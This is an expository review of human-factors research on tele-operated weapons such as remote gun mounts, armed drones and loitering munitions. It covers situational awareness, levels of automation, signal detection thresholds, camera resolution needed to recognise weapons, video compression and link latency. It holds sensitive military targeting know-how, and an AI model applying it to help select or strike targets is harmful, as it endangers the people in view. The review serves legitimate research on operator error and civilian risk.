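# Operator interfaces, situational awareness and automation bias in tele-operated weapons

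## Firing a weapon through a screen: the basic ideas

A tele-operated weapon is one that an operator aims and fires from a distance, using a screen and a data link. The distance may be a metre or two, as when a gunner in the back seat of a vehicle works a machine gun on the roof, or thousands of kilometres, as when a crew in the United States flies an armed drone over another continent. In both cases the operator never sees the target directly. A camera or radar collects signals, the link carries them, and the operator decides based on what a display shows. Most research on these weapons is in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and it borrows heavily from aviation and undersea robotics.

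Such weapons are now common. Drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine, according to an estimate Reuters reported in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Straits Times, autumn 2026).

### Four kinds of tele-operated weapon

The simplest kind of tele-operated weapon is a gun mount that a soldier controls from inside a vehicle or shelter. The US Army's version, the Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station (CROWS), sits on top of a vehicle and carries a machine gun or grenade launcher, a daytime camera and a heat-sensing thermal camera. Sauret (2017), in *Weapon system moves Reserve gunners to the safety of the backseat*, described reservists learning to use it. Gunners used to stand in the turret, exposed to gunfire and to injury if the vehicle rolled over. With CROWS they sit inside, watch a small screen with a digital crosshair,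 and steer the mount with a joystick. A laser measures the distance to the target, and a tracking function can keep the weapon aimed at a target moving at up to 25 miles per hour, even when it passes behind an object.

One sergeant told Sauret that "what you see on the screen is just like the real thing". He was comparing it with a hatch in a bouncing truck, and the steady picture is a real improvement on that. But the screen shows only one slice of the scene at a time, so the gunner has to turn the mount to look all the way round.

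Two people share the work of operating an armed drone from a distance. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper*, a fact sheet current as of January 2025, a pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission while a second crew member operates the sensors and guides the weapons. The crew can watch video from daylight, infrared and shortwave-infrared cameras, either as separate streams or fused into one, and also has a radar that makes images. A team near the battlefield handles take-off and landing, and a crew in the United States controls the rest of the flight by satellite. The aircraft's main job is gathering intelligence and striking comes second, so a crew may have watched a place for a long time before anyone considers firing.

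Small drones flown by camera view, often called first-person-view drones, usually have one person flying, searching and aiming. The pilot watches live video from the drone's camera, typically in goggles, and steers with hand-held sticks. In the common attack version, the drone carries the explosive into the target, so the video ends at impact or earlier. Pure hand-flying is already giving way to a mix of manual and automated control. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators still chose the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could correct its course after losing the radio signal and could identify and prioritise targets with its own computer vision. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online national-security law journal Just Security, gives this account of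 the operation.

The remaining kind is a missile that sends back pictures in flight, so that its operator can shift the aim or, with some types, call off the attack. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target, work in much the same way. Just Security reports that people largely piloted earlier versions of one of them, the American Switchblade 600, and gave up control only at the final dive. If the link broke, its guidance could still pursue a target that the operator had selected. The operator therefore loses control at a definite point shortly before the weapon arrives, and cannot correct a misunderstanding after that.

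### Where tele-operation ends and autonomy begins

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on the subject, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Turkish news outlet Anews noted in November 2026 that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. A tele-operator has chosen a particular target, but may be wrong about what it is.

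A weapon can be tele-operated and heavily automated at once. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, prioritise selected targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target in the final approach, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. Rules can also limit what a weapon does by itself. Anduril, an American defence company, builds a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call to engage or abort. Just Security treats the choice to let a machine act as part of what makes it autonomous.

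The U.S. Department of Defense excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones, from the directive. These weapons are therefore exempt from its interface requirements, which are that trained operators can readily understand the interface, that it gives clear feedback on the system's status, and that there are clear procedures for switching functions on and off. This is odd, because an operator who steers a munition by hand all the way to the target depends on the display at least as much as any other operator.

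The definitions are also changing. In 2026 a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, and in November the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave their expert group two more years to work on rules for autonomous weapons. There is a separate dispute, centred on tele-operated weapons, over whether a person who merely approves a machine's choice is really in control.

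### Why so much of the evidence comes from air defence

Crews defending against aircraft and missiles were firing at targets displayed as data long before anyone put a camera on an armed drone. CNAS (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, traces the practice to SAGE, a computer network that directed the air defence of the United States from the late 1950s. SAGE combined reports from many radars into "tracks", the computer's running records of individual objects in the air, and highlighted the defences that were in range to intercept. Operators then gave the order. SAGE closely resembled a present-day weapon with a decision aid, which is software that labels, ranks or recommends targets or actions to a person who decides.

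There is a wealth of evidence on air defence partly because the field is old. I think a better reason, methodologically, is that its errors can come to light. An aircraft has a registration, a flight plan and a crew, so investigators can establish what it was after a mistaken shot. They often never learn for certain who a man was when he was seen on a road in infrared from several kilometres up. Formal inquiries published much of what they found after air-defence crews shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and allied jets in 2003. Laboratories can also imitate an air-defence console fairly faithfully, because the real one is a screen full of symbols.

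Findings from air defence apply only partly to drone crews. An air-defence operator reads height, speed and an identity label, and may have seconds or minutes to act, while a drone crew watches video of people, sometimes for hours. Findings about trust in a machine's label should carry over fairly well, but findings about recognising what a picture shows will not, so evidence on recognition has to come from studies that use video.

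### The loop from sensor to weapon

Thomas Sheridan (1989), an MIT engineer who did much to found the study of remote control, described teleoperation as an extension of human sensing and manipulating. It connects a person, through a communication link, to artificial sensors and actuators (devices that move or act). When the actuator is a weapon, the operator, link, sensors and weapon form a loop.

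Firing a weapon through a screen involves a loop that starts at the sensor, which covers only part of the scene and records only some of its properties; a thermal camera, for example, records heat but not colour. The link carries the signal to the operator, and may delay it, degrade it or drop it. The display turns the signal into an image overlaid with symbols and labels, and can hide important details or show a guess as though it were a measurement. The operator judges what is there and whether to fire, and can overlook things, misread them or act on what they expected to see. The controls turn the decision into a command, which can be wrong if the operator presses the wrong button or is mistaken about which mode the system is in. The command then travels back over the link, with a further delay. The weapon can malfunction, or work correctly but arrive after the scene has changed. The sensor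 records the effect and the loop begins again, unless the weapon carried the camera and destroyed it.

Faults early in the loop are hard for the operator to detect, because the operator has no second view to compare with the first. An image two seconds old looks like a live one, and a mistaken label looks like a correct one. In its directive, the U.S. Department of Defense also views failure broadly, listing causes that include human error, faulty interaction between human and machine, degraded communications, software errors, enemy interference and unanticipated situations.

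This makes "operator error" a poor place to end an inquiry, because the operator's judgement is one link among several, and the three before it shape what the operator has to judge.

### Situational awareness and how to measure it

The operator's grasp of the situation at that point in the loop is usually called situational awareness. It consists of noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. The American human-factors researcher Mica Endsley calls these parts perception, comprehension and projection in her formal definition, which IEEE's *Situational Awareness* reproduces. Her definition also ties what a person perceives to a particular region and period. Researchers call the three parts levels 1, 2 and 3.

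Take an invented case. A drone crew is watching a pickup truck that has stopped beside a farm building.

At level 1, perception, the crew notices the truck, two men lifting long thin objects out of it, and a minibus some way down the road. A crew that has zoomed in on the men may never see the minibus, because it is outside the frame.

At level 2, comprehension, the crew works out whether the objects are rockets or irrigation pipes. A half-dug trench in the next field would suggest pipes, if somebody connects it with the truck. A briefing that morning about rocket teams would make the crew more likely to think the objects are rockets.

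Level 3 is projection. Suppose the crew is right that the objects are rockets. A missile will take about twenty seconds to arrive, and by then the minibus will be passing the truck. If the crew fires without anticipating this, it will kill the passengers, even if it has seen and understood everything in the current scene.

The example also shows why the levels should be separated. A wider view would help the crew that missed the minibus but not the crew that took pipes for rockets. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, identified attention and working memory, the small store that holds what people are currently thinking about, as the critical limits on acquiring and interpreting information. Both limits affect the crew here, who can attend closely to the men or broadly to the road, and who must rely on memory once the minibus has left the frame.

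Awareness is hard to measure because people cannot report what they have failed to notice. Operators who rate their own awareness after an exercise also tend to rate it higher if things turned out well. Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to address these problems, and UC San Diego's *Situational Awareness* dates it to flight simulations in 1988. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the displays, and asks questions about the scene. In the truck case, the experimenter might ask how many people are near the vehicle, what they are unloading, and where the minibus will be in twenty seconds. The experimenter can score each reply against the true state of the simulation, then restart the exercise and freeze it again later.

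Critics of SAGAT have objected that stopping the task disturbs it and that the answers test memory. A rival method, the Situation Present Assessment Technique, leaves the displays visible and measures how long the operator takes to answer. Across 243 pooled studies, the two methods predicted performance about equally well. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews in the journal *Human Factors*, found 38 measurement tools, most with little supporting evidence. SAGAT had the most extensive support, but also drew complaints that it is awkward to use. A more basic limit is that nobody can freeze a real engagement, so the scores in this field come from simulators. What a crew knew in combat has to be pieced together from recordings and testimony.

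Situational awareness does not translate directly into results. Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton (2012) reviewed 53 publications for the Canadian defence research agency in *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review* and found that researchers mostly measure situational awareness, workload and task performance. Giving one operator more vehicles generally raised workload and lowered awareness, but its effect on performance was inconsistent. An operator can succeed despite poor awareness, and an experiment that counts only successful shots will miss this.

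### Ten levels of automation

The loop so far has a person doing the judging. How much of that judging a machine takes over is the level of automation, and the standard scale for it began under water. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying people who remotely controlled undersea vehicles to search for and recover objects, and wanted a way to describe how a person and a computer might share the work. In the form in which later researchers usually restate it, the scale runs:

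1. The computer gives no help; the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
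9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

Levels 2 to 4 cover decision aids. At level 5, approval control, the weapon fires only if a person says yes. At level 6, veto control, it fires unless a person says no within a set time. An operator who is too distracted to respond therefore prevents a shot at level 5 but permits one at level 6. The Pentagon draws the line for autonomy at about the same place, because its directive counts a weapon that can select and attack targets unless somebody stops it as autonomous, though "operator-supervised".

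The scale describes one decision at a time, and a weapon involves several. A CROWS gunner who picks out a target by eye is working at level 1, but the tracking function then keeps the gun on the target with little further help. A single number for the whole weapon would obscure this difference, so later researchers often rate gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting separately. The levels also don't reflect how much time and evidence the operator has. An operator who approves a strike is at level 5 whether they have ten minutes and three camera angles or ten seconds and a coloured box.

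### Hits, false alarms and the decision threshold

At any level of automation, a person or a machine has to sort people and objects into threats and non-threats on imperfect evidence. The standard account is signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, at first largely for radar. It allows four outcomes. Calling a real threat a threat is a hit, and overlooking one is a miss. Calling a harmless person a threat is a false alarm, and leaving that person alone is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of real threats that the operator flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless people flagged.

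Signal detection theory separates two things that people often lump together as "accuracy". Sensitivity is how well the evidence and the operator's skill distinguish threats from non-threats. The decision threshold is how much evidence the operator requires before saying "threat". A sharper camera can raise sensitivity. Fear, orders or a recent attack can move the threshold without changing sensitivity, in which case hits (threats correctly identified) and false alarms rise or fall together.

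Suppose 100 people are in view and 10 of them are armed. (Being armed stands in here for being a threat, which is a simplification: a shepherd or a friendly guard may carry a rifle.) The operator recognises 90% of the armed people and wrongly flags 10% of the unarmed ones. That gives:

- armed people flagged: 90% of 10, which is 9;
- unarmed people flagged: 10% of 90, which is 9;
- people flagged in all: 18, of whom 9, or half, are unarmed.

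If one person in ten is armed, an operator who correctly identifies 90% of the armed and 90% of the unarmed is right about only half the people they flag as armed. The 10% false-alarm rate applies to the unarmed, who are far more numerous, and is easy to mistake for the share of flagged people who are unarmed.

Moving the threshold changes the mix of misses and false alarms. In the standard version of the theory, the evidence for each group follows a bell curve of the same width, and sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into a distance on the standard bell curve. For this operator, d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56. If d′ stays the same but the operator requires more evidence before flagging someone, so that the hit rate falls to 70%, the false-alarm rate drops to about 2%. The operator then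 flags 7 armed people and about 2 unarmed ones, and misses 3 armed people. If the operator requires less evidence, so that the hit rate rises to 99%, the false-alarm rate rises to about 41%. The operator then flags nearly all the armed people and about 37 unarmed ones.

| Threshold | Armed people flagged (of 10) | Unarmed people flagged (of 90) | Share of flagged who are unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
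| Strict | 7 | about 2 | about 1 in 5 |
| Middle | 9 | 9 | 1 in 2 |
| Loose | about 10 | about 37 | about 4 in 5 |

The best row depends on how bad each mistake is. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, the operator should flag a person only when the evidence is at least nine times likelier to come from an armed person than from an unarmed one, because the unarmed outnumber the armed nine to one. The middle threshold makes sense only if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. That is a judgement about the value of lives on either side of the camera, which no display can settle. The U.S. Department of Defense makes such a judgement in general terms when it explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting the mission's objectives, rather than avoiding all risk by never firing.

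A decision aid gives the operator one more piece of evidence. Used well, it raises sensitivity, the operator's ability to tell targets from non-targets. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequately checking evidence that contradicts it. An operator prone to this bias in effect lets whoever set the machine's threshold decide how much evidence is enough to call something a target.

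The rarity of real threats matters as much as the operator's skill. If an operator flags 90% of armed people and 10% of unarmed people, then among 1,000 people, 10 of them armed, the operator will flag 9 armed people and 99 unarmed ones. More than nine in ten of the people flagged will be unarmed.

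## What the camera and display let the operator see

The camera limits how well an operator can tell armed people from unarmed ones. If a rifle and a shovel make the same pattern of pixels on the screen, even a skilled operator cannot tell them apart by sight and has to go by context or by what they expected to find. A more detailed view usually shows less of the scene.

### Width of view against detail

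A camera's field of view is the angle it takes in. Zooming in narrows the angle, so each pixel (a dot in the image) covers less ground. The width of the scene is twice the distance times the tangent of half the angle, so a 2-degree view at 3 km is about 105 m wide (2 × 3,000 m × tan 1°). If the image is 640 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 16 cm. A rifle 1 m long, side-on to the camera, spans six pixels, and a phone spans one.

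If the operator zooms out to a 20-degree field of view, the scene is more than a kilometre wide and includes the roads and neighbouring houses, but each pixel covers about 1.7 m. A standing man is roughly one pixel tall, and the rifle is not visible.

A better camera shows more detail, but doubling the width of the view still halves that detail. With 1,920 pixels across the same 105 m, the rifle spans 18 pixels and the phone about three. These figures are best cases because they count only pixels, and haze, vibration and an imperfect lens blur the picture further.

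### How much detail recognition takes

The usual yardstick dates from 1958, when John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US Army, matched military targets with patterns of dark and light bars. He looked for the finest pattern observers could make out under the conditions in which they could just manage a given task with the real target. One dark bar plus one light bar makes a cycle, or line pair, and a digital image needs at least two pixels to show it. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015), a review for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gives the number of cycles he found necessary. The pixel column doubles those numbers.

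| Task | Cycles across the target | Pixels, at least | What the observer can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 | 2 | Something of military interest is there |
| Orientation | 1.4 | 3 | Which way it is facing |
| Recognition | 4.0 | 8 | Its class, such as jeep or tank |
| Identification | 6.4 | 13 | Which member of the class |

These figures give the detail at which a group of observers answered correctly half the time, though people often quote them as the detail an observer needs to be sure. Johnson and a colleague later published a formula for other amounts of detail. If *r* is the number of cycles available divided by the number in the table, the chance of success is *r*^E / (1 + *r*^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7*r*. Half the listed detail gives about an 11% chance, and twice the listed detail gives about 95%. An operator who wants a 95% chance of being right therefore has to accept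 a field of view half as wide as the one that gives a 50% chance.

The 50% is also a hit rate reported without a false-alarm rate. Observers differ in how readily they respond. In a 1995 experiment by Valeton and Bijl, summarised by Sjaardema and colleagues, military observers tended to respond to a stimulus, while civilians waited until they were certain. In signal-detection terms, the military observers had a looser threshold, which makes the same camera score better on Johnson's scale.

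Johnson's scale was for vehicles. Adomeit (2012), in *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects*, tested a decision closer to the one a drone crew faces. He used an infrared camera at four distances to film a person holding one of 13 objects in front of the chest, including an AK-47, an axe and a shovel. Seventeen observers then picked the object from the list with no time limit. From their answers he derived a provisional standard of 2.5 line pairs to tell that the person is carrying something, 3.5 to tell a weapon from civilian equipment, and 5 to name the object. He counted the line pairs across 24 cm, not the whole length of a rifle.

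With the 640-pixel camera, five line pairs across 24 cm require ten pixels, or 2.4 cm per pixel, so the whole picture can be only about 15 m wide. It can be about 22 m wide if the operator only needs to tell a weapon from a tool, and about 31 m wide if the operator only needs to tell that the person is holding something. The view in the worked example was 105 m wide. An operator who looks at that picture and reports a man with a rifle may be right, but most of the evidence has come from things other than the object's shape, such as the man's posture, his location or the morning's briefing.

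Adomeit calls his values preliminary because he tested only one way of holding the object and no movement, and movement could make recognition easier or harder. Results also depend on which objects are tested. In *Handheld threat object identification performance of 2D visible imagery*, Krapels, Driggers and colleagues (2005) mixed weapons with objects that resemble them, pairing a hand grenade with a mobile phone, for example. In an Australian experiment on AI advice, a camera was mistaken for a rifle.

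### The measure that replaced Johnson's

Johnson's method depends only on the finest bar pattern an observer can resolve, so two images can score the same even if one shows every coarser detail clearly and the other shows it with little contrast. Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, called this a fundamental flaw and proposed the Targeting Task Performance (TTP) metric, which military laboratories adopted in place of Johnson's method.

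At each level of detail, from broad shapes to the finest features, TTP divides the target's contrast with its background by the faintest contrast that the eye and camera together can detect, then takes the square root. It adds up the results for the levels where the target is visible and adjusts the total for the target's size and distance. This total replaces Johnson's cycles. In *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric*, Hixson, Jacobs and Vollmerhausen (2004) equate about 2.7 TTP cycles with one Johnson cycle for recognition and identification.

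Under the newer measure, doubling the TTP value that gives a 50% chance of success raises the chance to only about 80%, a smaller gain than the older measure predicts. The newer measure is also less convenient because it has no general table, so researchers have to measure the 50% point separately for each set of targets.

Neither measure predicts what a particular operator will see. Sjaardema and colleagues report a 1969 test of symbol recognition in which individual scores ranged from 50% to 97%, and they say the field's main gap is its neglect of differences between observers. In another experiment they cite, the cycles needed for detection rose from 0.5 to 2.5 as scene clutter went from low to high. In a 2008 study, contrast-enhancing software did not significantly improve recognition, probably because the details that mattered had never reached the sensor.

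### Frame rate and compression

The video must then fit within the capacity of the data link. Uncompressed black-and-white video of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 shades of grey and 30 frames a second, takes about 74 million bits a second. *Human-Robot Interface*, a review by Chen, Haas and colleagues (2006) for the US Army Research Laboratory, explains that a system short of capacity can send fewer frames, fewer pixels or fewer shades of grey.

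Low frame rates mostly impair the operator's handling of motion. *Review of Low Frame Rate Effects on Human Performance* (Chen and Thropp, 2007) covers more than 50 studies and found strong support for a threshold of around 15 frames a second for many tasks. Performance at around 10 was weaker but acceptable, and people will readily watch video at 5. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers of a remote ground vehicle took longer and reported more workload at 2 or 4 frames a second, but their identification of targets did not differ significantly between 2 and 16.

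A low frame rate can still be good enough for recognising a parked truck, but it works less well for a person in motion. At 5 frames a second, someone running at 5 m a second moves a metre between frames, which is six pixels in the example, and a quick arm movement may appear in one frame or none.

Compression saves capacity by discarding information that the software treats as unimportant. In *Visual acuity, contrast sensitivity, and range performance with compressed motion video*, Bijl and de Vries (2010) measured how this affects what observers can see. They filmed small triangles of various sizes and contrasts against a complex background, with the camera still or turning at one of two speeds, and compressed the video to 4, 2 or 1 million bits a second. Observers had to say which way each triangle pointed. Compression barely reduced their ability to see small, sharp triangles, but heavy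 compression combined with a moving camera greatly reduced their ability to see faint ones.

This can mislead an operator, because the picture still looks sharp. Roof edges and road markings survive, but a person in dust-coloured clothes may fade into the ground as the camera pans, with no warning on the screen. How much the operator loses also depends on the task. In *Effects of Video Bandwidth Compression Processing on Operator Performance*, an early study for a US Army drone, observers were significantly worse at detecting vehicles at 15 to 1 compression, but their recognition had already suffered at 7.5 to 1.

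### Heat, colour and camera angle

A thermal camera is better at showing that something warm is there than at showing what it is. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 1998 compilation in which detection took an average of 1.8 cycles in infrared and 4.6 in visible light, though results varied widely between tests. Identification, however, took more cycles in infrared. In *Fifty-percent probability of identification (N50) comparison for targets*, O'Connor, Driggers and colleagues (2003) showed observers 12 targets from 12 angles with increasing blur. For a 50% chance of identifying a target, observers needed 11.5 cycles in infrared and 7.5 in visible light, possibly because heat images lose details such as paint.

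Combining low-light and thermal images does not always help. *Assessing handheld object ID performance of digital night vision VNIR/LWIR fusion* (Bergström, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people identified handheld objects in merged images. Most of the merged images gave better results than the low-light image alone, but most also gave worse results than the thermal image alone, because the low-light image had little contrast.

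The camera's angle can matter as much as its quality. Sjaardema and colleagues mention a study in which correct identification of the same aircraft varied by as much as 60% with the viewing angle. A rifle pointing 30 degrees away from the line of sight looks half as long as it does from the side, so the six pixels become three.

A single camera also makes depth hard to judge. Chen and colleagues describe accidents at Sandia in which operators drove remote vehicles onto uniform slopes, mistook them for level ground, and noticed the slope only when the vehicles rolled over.

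### The loss of sound and peripheral vision

A gunner standing in a turret can hear a shot or glimpse movement at the edge of vision and turn towards it, but a remote operator's screen gives no such cues about what lies outside the camera's view. Chen and colleagues report that drivers with a restricted view have more trouble judging speed and time to collision, and that peripheral vision helps drivers stay in their lane.

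The effect of losing sound is harder to measure. A drone crew on another continent does not hear shouting, an engine starting, or children. Designers can replace some missing senses with signals, but these can only convey what a sensor has detected. In *An XR-Based System for Enhanced Spatial Awareness in Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (2026), headset users agreed that vibration in the hand controllers helped them avoid collisions.

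### What a narrow view does to awareness

Researchers call the effect of a narrow view the "keyhole effect" or "looking through a soda straw." It harms each of the three levels of situational awareness in a different way.

Perception suffers first, because the operator has to search a scene that a person on the spot would take in at a glance. A 1969 review that Sjaardema and colleagues summarise found that observers search likely areas too often, forget to search others, and find targets faster in the centre of an image than at the edges.

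Operators have trouble understanding the scene because they have to piece it together from memory. Chen and colleagues cite research on change blindness, in which people fail to notice that something has changed between one view and the next. They also describe a robot that got stuck on a metal rod in the rubble of the World Trade Center. Its operator had to rely on the robot's own video and could not tell from it what was wrong.

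The case of the truck and the minibus illustrates the harm to projection. If the minibus is travelling at 50 km an hour, or about 14 m a second, it covers about 280 m in the 20 seconds a missile takes to arrive. A view 105 m wide and centred on the truck reaches only 52 m to either side, so the minibus enters it less than four seconds before impact. To have the minibus in view at launch, the crew would need a picture about 560 m wide, in which each pixel covers 87 cm and a rifle is a single dot. No single setting of this camera lets the crew both identify the rifle that would justify the shot and see the approaching minibus that would rule it out.

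### Putting the map and the video together

One remedy is to give the operator a wide view and a narrow one at the same time. When a map is shown beside the video, the operator has to work out how the two fit together. Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007), in *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, combined them in a single display. It draws the map as a three-dimensional scene with a model of the robot in it, and places the live video in the direction the camera is pointing. They compared this display with the side-by-side layout in a series of experiments with ground robots.

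| Task | Participants | Side by side | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a route, simulated robot | 32 | 249 s | 212 s |
| Follow a route, real robot | 8 | 553 s | 270 s |
| Explore a room, simulated | 60, half on each display | 272 s | 178 s |
| Check side corridors with a steerable camera, simulated | 88, half on each display | 250 s | 157 s |
| Find and describe people in cells within six minutes, simulated | 18 | 18.1 places | 21.1 places |

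The room times cover only people who finished. Of the 30 people who used the side-by-side layout, 17 got the robot hopelessly stuck, compared with 9 of the 30 who used the combined layout.

Another of their experiments suggests why the layout matters. Participants drove through mazes with only a map, only video, or both. With the side-by-side layout, people in simulation were slower with both than with the map alone, and people in a real building were no faster with both than with video alone. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that the map and video competed for attention. With the combined display, having both did not slow people in simulation and gave the fastest times in the real building.

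The last row of the table is the most relevant to a weapon operator, and the gain there is modest. When the same 18 people searched a real building, they found no more objects with the combined display, but they spent 10% less time identifying each one. The display mainly helped people steer. It also relied on a map of walls, and a similar map of people would be out of date within seconds.

Researchers have since tried similar ideas with drones. *FleetScape* (2026) gave pilots headsets that showed a mixed-reality table, a virtual landscape laid over the room, with the camera picture above it and a status board to one side. Awareness of the drones' status still fell as fleets grew beyond five, and rated mental load rose from 4.2 to 6.3. Evidence on the crew stations of armed drones is thinner. Bray-Miners and colleagues found that displays using sound or touch as well as sight eased some of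 the load of controlling several vehicles, but they identified a gap in research with real rather than simulated vehicles.

### Headsets and cameras that follow the head

Another remedy is to let the operator look around naturally. In telepresence, the operator wears a headset, and a remote camera turns as the operator's head turns. In *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence for Navigation*, Zaman, ElSayed and colleagues (2026) had 17 people guide a four-legged robot through a foam maze and photograph circles on the walls while ignoring triangles. Each person drove by joystick or by walking on a treadmill, and aimed the camera by joystick or by turning their head.

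With joystick driving, the average run took 178 seconds when people steered the camera with their heads and 258 when they steered it with a joystick. Part of that gap may arise because people who did everything by joystick had to switch the sticks between driving and looking. But treadmill walkers, who didn't have to switch, were also faster with head steering, at 214 seconds against 282. People photographed nearly all the circles with either method, so the experiment shows that head steering saves time and effort but cannot show that it helps people notice more.

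In *Robust Immersive Bilateral Teleoperation of Beyond-Human-Scale Systems with Enhanced Transparency* (2025), operators of a large remote machine finished a task in 25 seconds with a headset and 45 with a monitor. Operators using the monitor could not turn the camera by moving their heads, so the faster time may have come from the headset's display, the ability to look around, or both.

The best-known drawback of headsets is motion sickness, which can occur when people see movement that their inner ear does not sense. Chen and colleagues describe a trial in which people drove an armoured vehicle using either a headset or periscopes. Drivers had better control and faster times with the headset, but several had to withdraw because they felt ill while wearing it. Zaman and colleagues recorded little sickness, but they had excluded anyone who said they were prone to it. An army could screen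 operators in the same way, but it would have fewer people to choose from.

Newer designs reduce motion sickness by making the headset picture depend less on the robot's movement. *Vision in Action* (2025) compared ordinary stereo video with a view that the headset draws from a three-dimensional model of the scene. The eight users were slightly slower with the model but felt significantly less sick, and six preferred it. *An XR-Based System for Enhanced Spatial Awareness in Mobile Robot Teleoperation* also separated the view from the robot's movement, and 95% of its participants reported no nausea, dizziness or fatigue. However, parts of a drawn view may be older than they look, which is a drawback for anyone deciding whether to fire.

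*Strategies to manage human factors in mixed reality helicopter pilot training* (2025), a review, found that a wider headset view improves awareness of the surroundings but is less comfortable and can worsen sickness. In *Geometry Aware Passthrough Mitigates Cybersickness* (2025), people wearing a headset that showed their own surroundings through cameras had more sickness and poorer depth perception when the headset did not correct the picture for the position of their eyes.

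Overlays, the symbols and labels drawn on top of the picture, let the operator read information without looking away. *SafeSpect* (2025) cites earlier work in which drone pilots had better awareness when the camera feed and signal status appeared in their line of sight than when they had to look down at a controller. But overlays also hide part of the picture. In the 105 m view, a label 60 pixels wide and 20 high covers a patch of ground about 10 m by 3 m, which is large enough to hold several people.

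## Delay between the operator and the weapon

The picture on an operator's screen is always delayed, and so are the commands sent to the weapon. Researchers call both delays lag or latency.

### Where the delay comes from

Every stage of the loop adds delay. A camera records at intervals, so an event is not recorded until the next frame. At 60 samples a second the average wait is only about 8 milliseconds (ms), but MacKenzie and Ware (1993), in *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, calculated that a display showing 10 frames a second runs at least 100 ms behind if it draws each frame in full before showing it. Cutting the frame rate to fit a low-bandwidth link therefore adds delay as well as making the picture jerkier. Compression adds more delay because the software compares frames and may hold several before it sends any.

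The screen also adds delay. Thirtyacre's doctoral dissertation on air combat, *The Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Command and Control Latency* (2021), cites tests that put the delay of virtual-reality headsets at 0.07 to 0.09 seconds, and assumes that an ordinary flat screen is about as slow. The operator's reaction time adds more. *ExtremControl* (2026), a paper on a humanoid robot that copies its operator's movements, gives a typical human reaction time of about 0.2 seconds. That is for a simple response, and deciding whether a man is armed takes far longer.

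The operator's command passes through the network and the control software before the motors move. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a paper on collecting data with remotely operated robots, advises designers to focus first on filtering, the robot's movement and the video, where most of the delay arises, and less on computing time.

Distance adds little delay unless the signal is relayed by a satellite in a high orbit. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through glass fibre, and radio waves take about 3 microseconds to travel a kilometre through air. These travel times set the shortest possible one-way delay.

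| Link | Shortest possible one-way time |
|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable, 20 km | 0.0001 s |
| Local radio, 20 km | 0.00007 s |
| Satellite 550 km up | 0.004 s |
| Geostationary satellite, 35,800 km up | 0.24 s |

With cable, local radio or a low-orbit satellite, nearly all the delay comes from the equipment at either end. *ExtremControl* reports a delay of 0.054 seconds between the operator's movement and the robot's, and around 0.2 seconds for many earlier systems. These figures are for laboratory robots, and a weapon with heavily compressed video could be slower. For aircraft flown by satellite, Thirtyacre gives a range of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds each way. The lower figure is almost entirely the signal's travel time up to a geostationary satellite and back down, so better electronics could not reduce it much.

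### Aiming at a past scene

A person walking at 1.4 m a second moves about 0.3 m in 0.2 seconds, roughly half the width of a body. In 1.8 seconds, a long but realistic satellite round trip, the same person moves 2.5 m, so an operator who puts the crosshair exactly on the walker and sends a command at once will have aimed at empty ground. In the 105 m view used earlier, the error is about 15 pixels, and the walker is about three pixels wide. A minibus at 50 km an hour would move 25 m in the same time.

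If the 1.8 seconds are split evenly between the two directions, the walker is already 1.3 m from where the screen shows him, and he covers another 1.3 m while the command is on its way. He moves further during the operator's reaction time. An operator working with a delay therefore has to estimate where everything is now, which is partly projection rather than perception, before anticipating where it will be when the weapon arrives.

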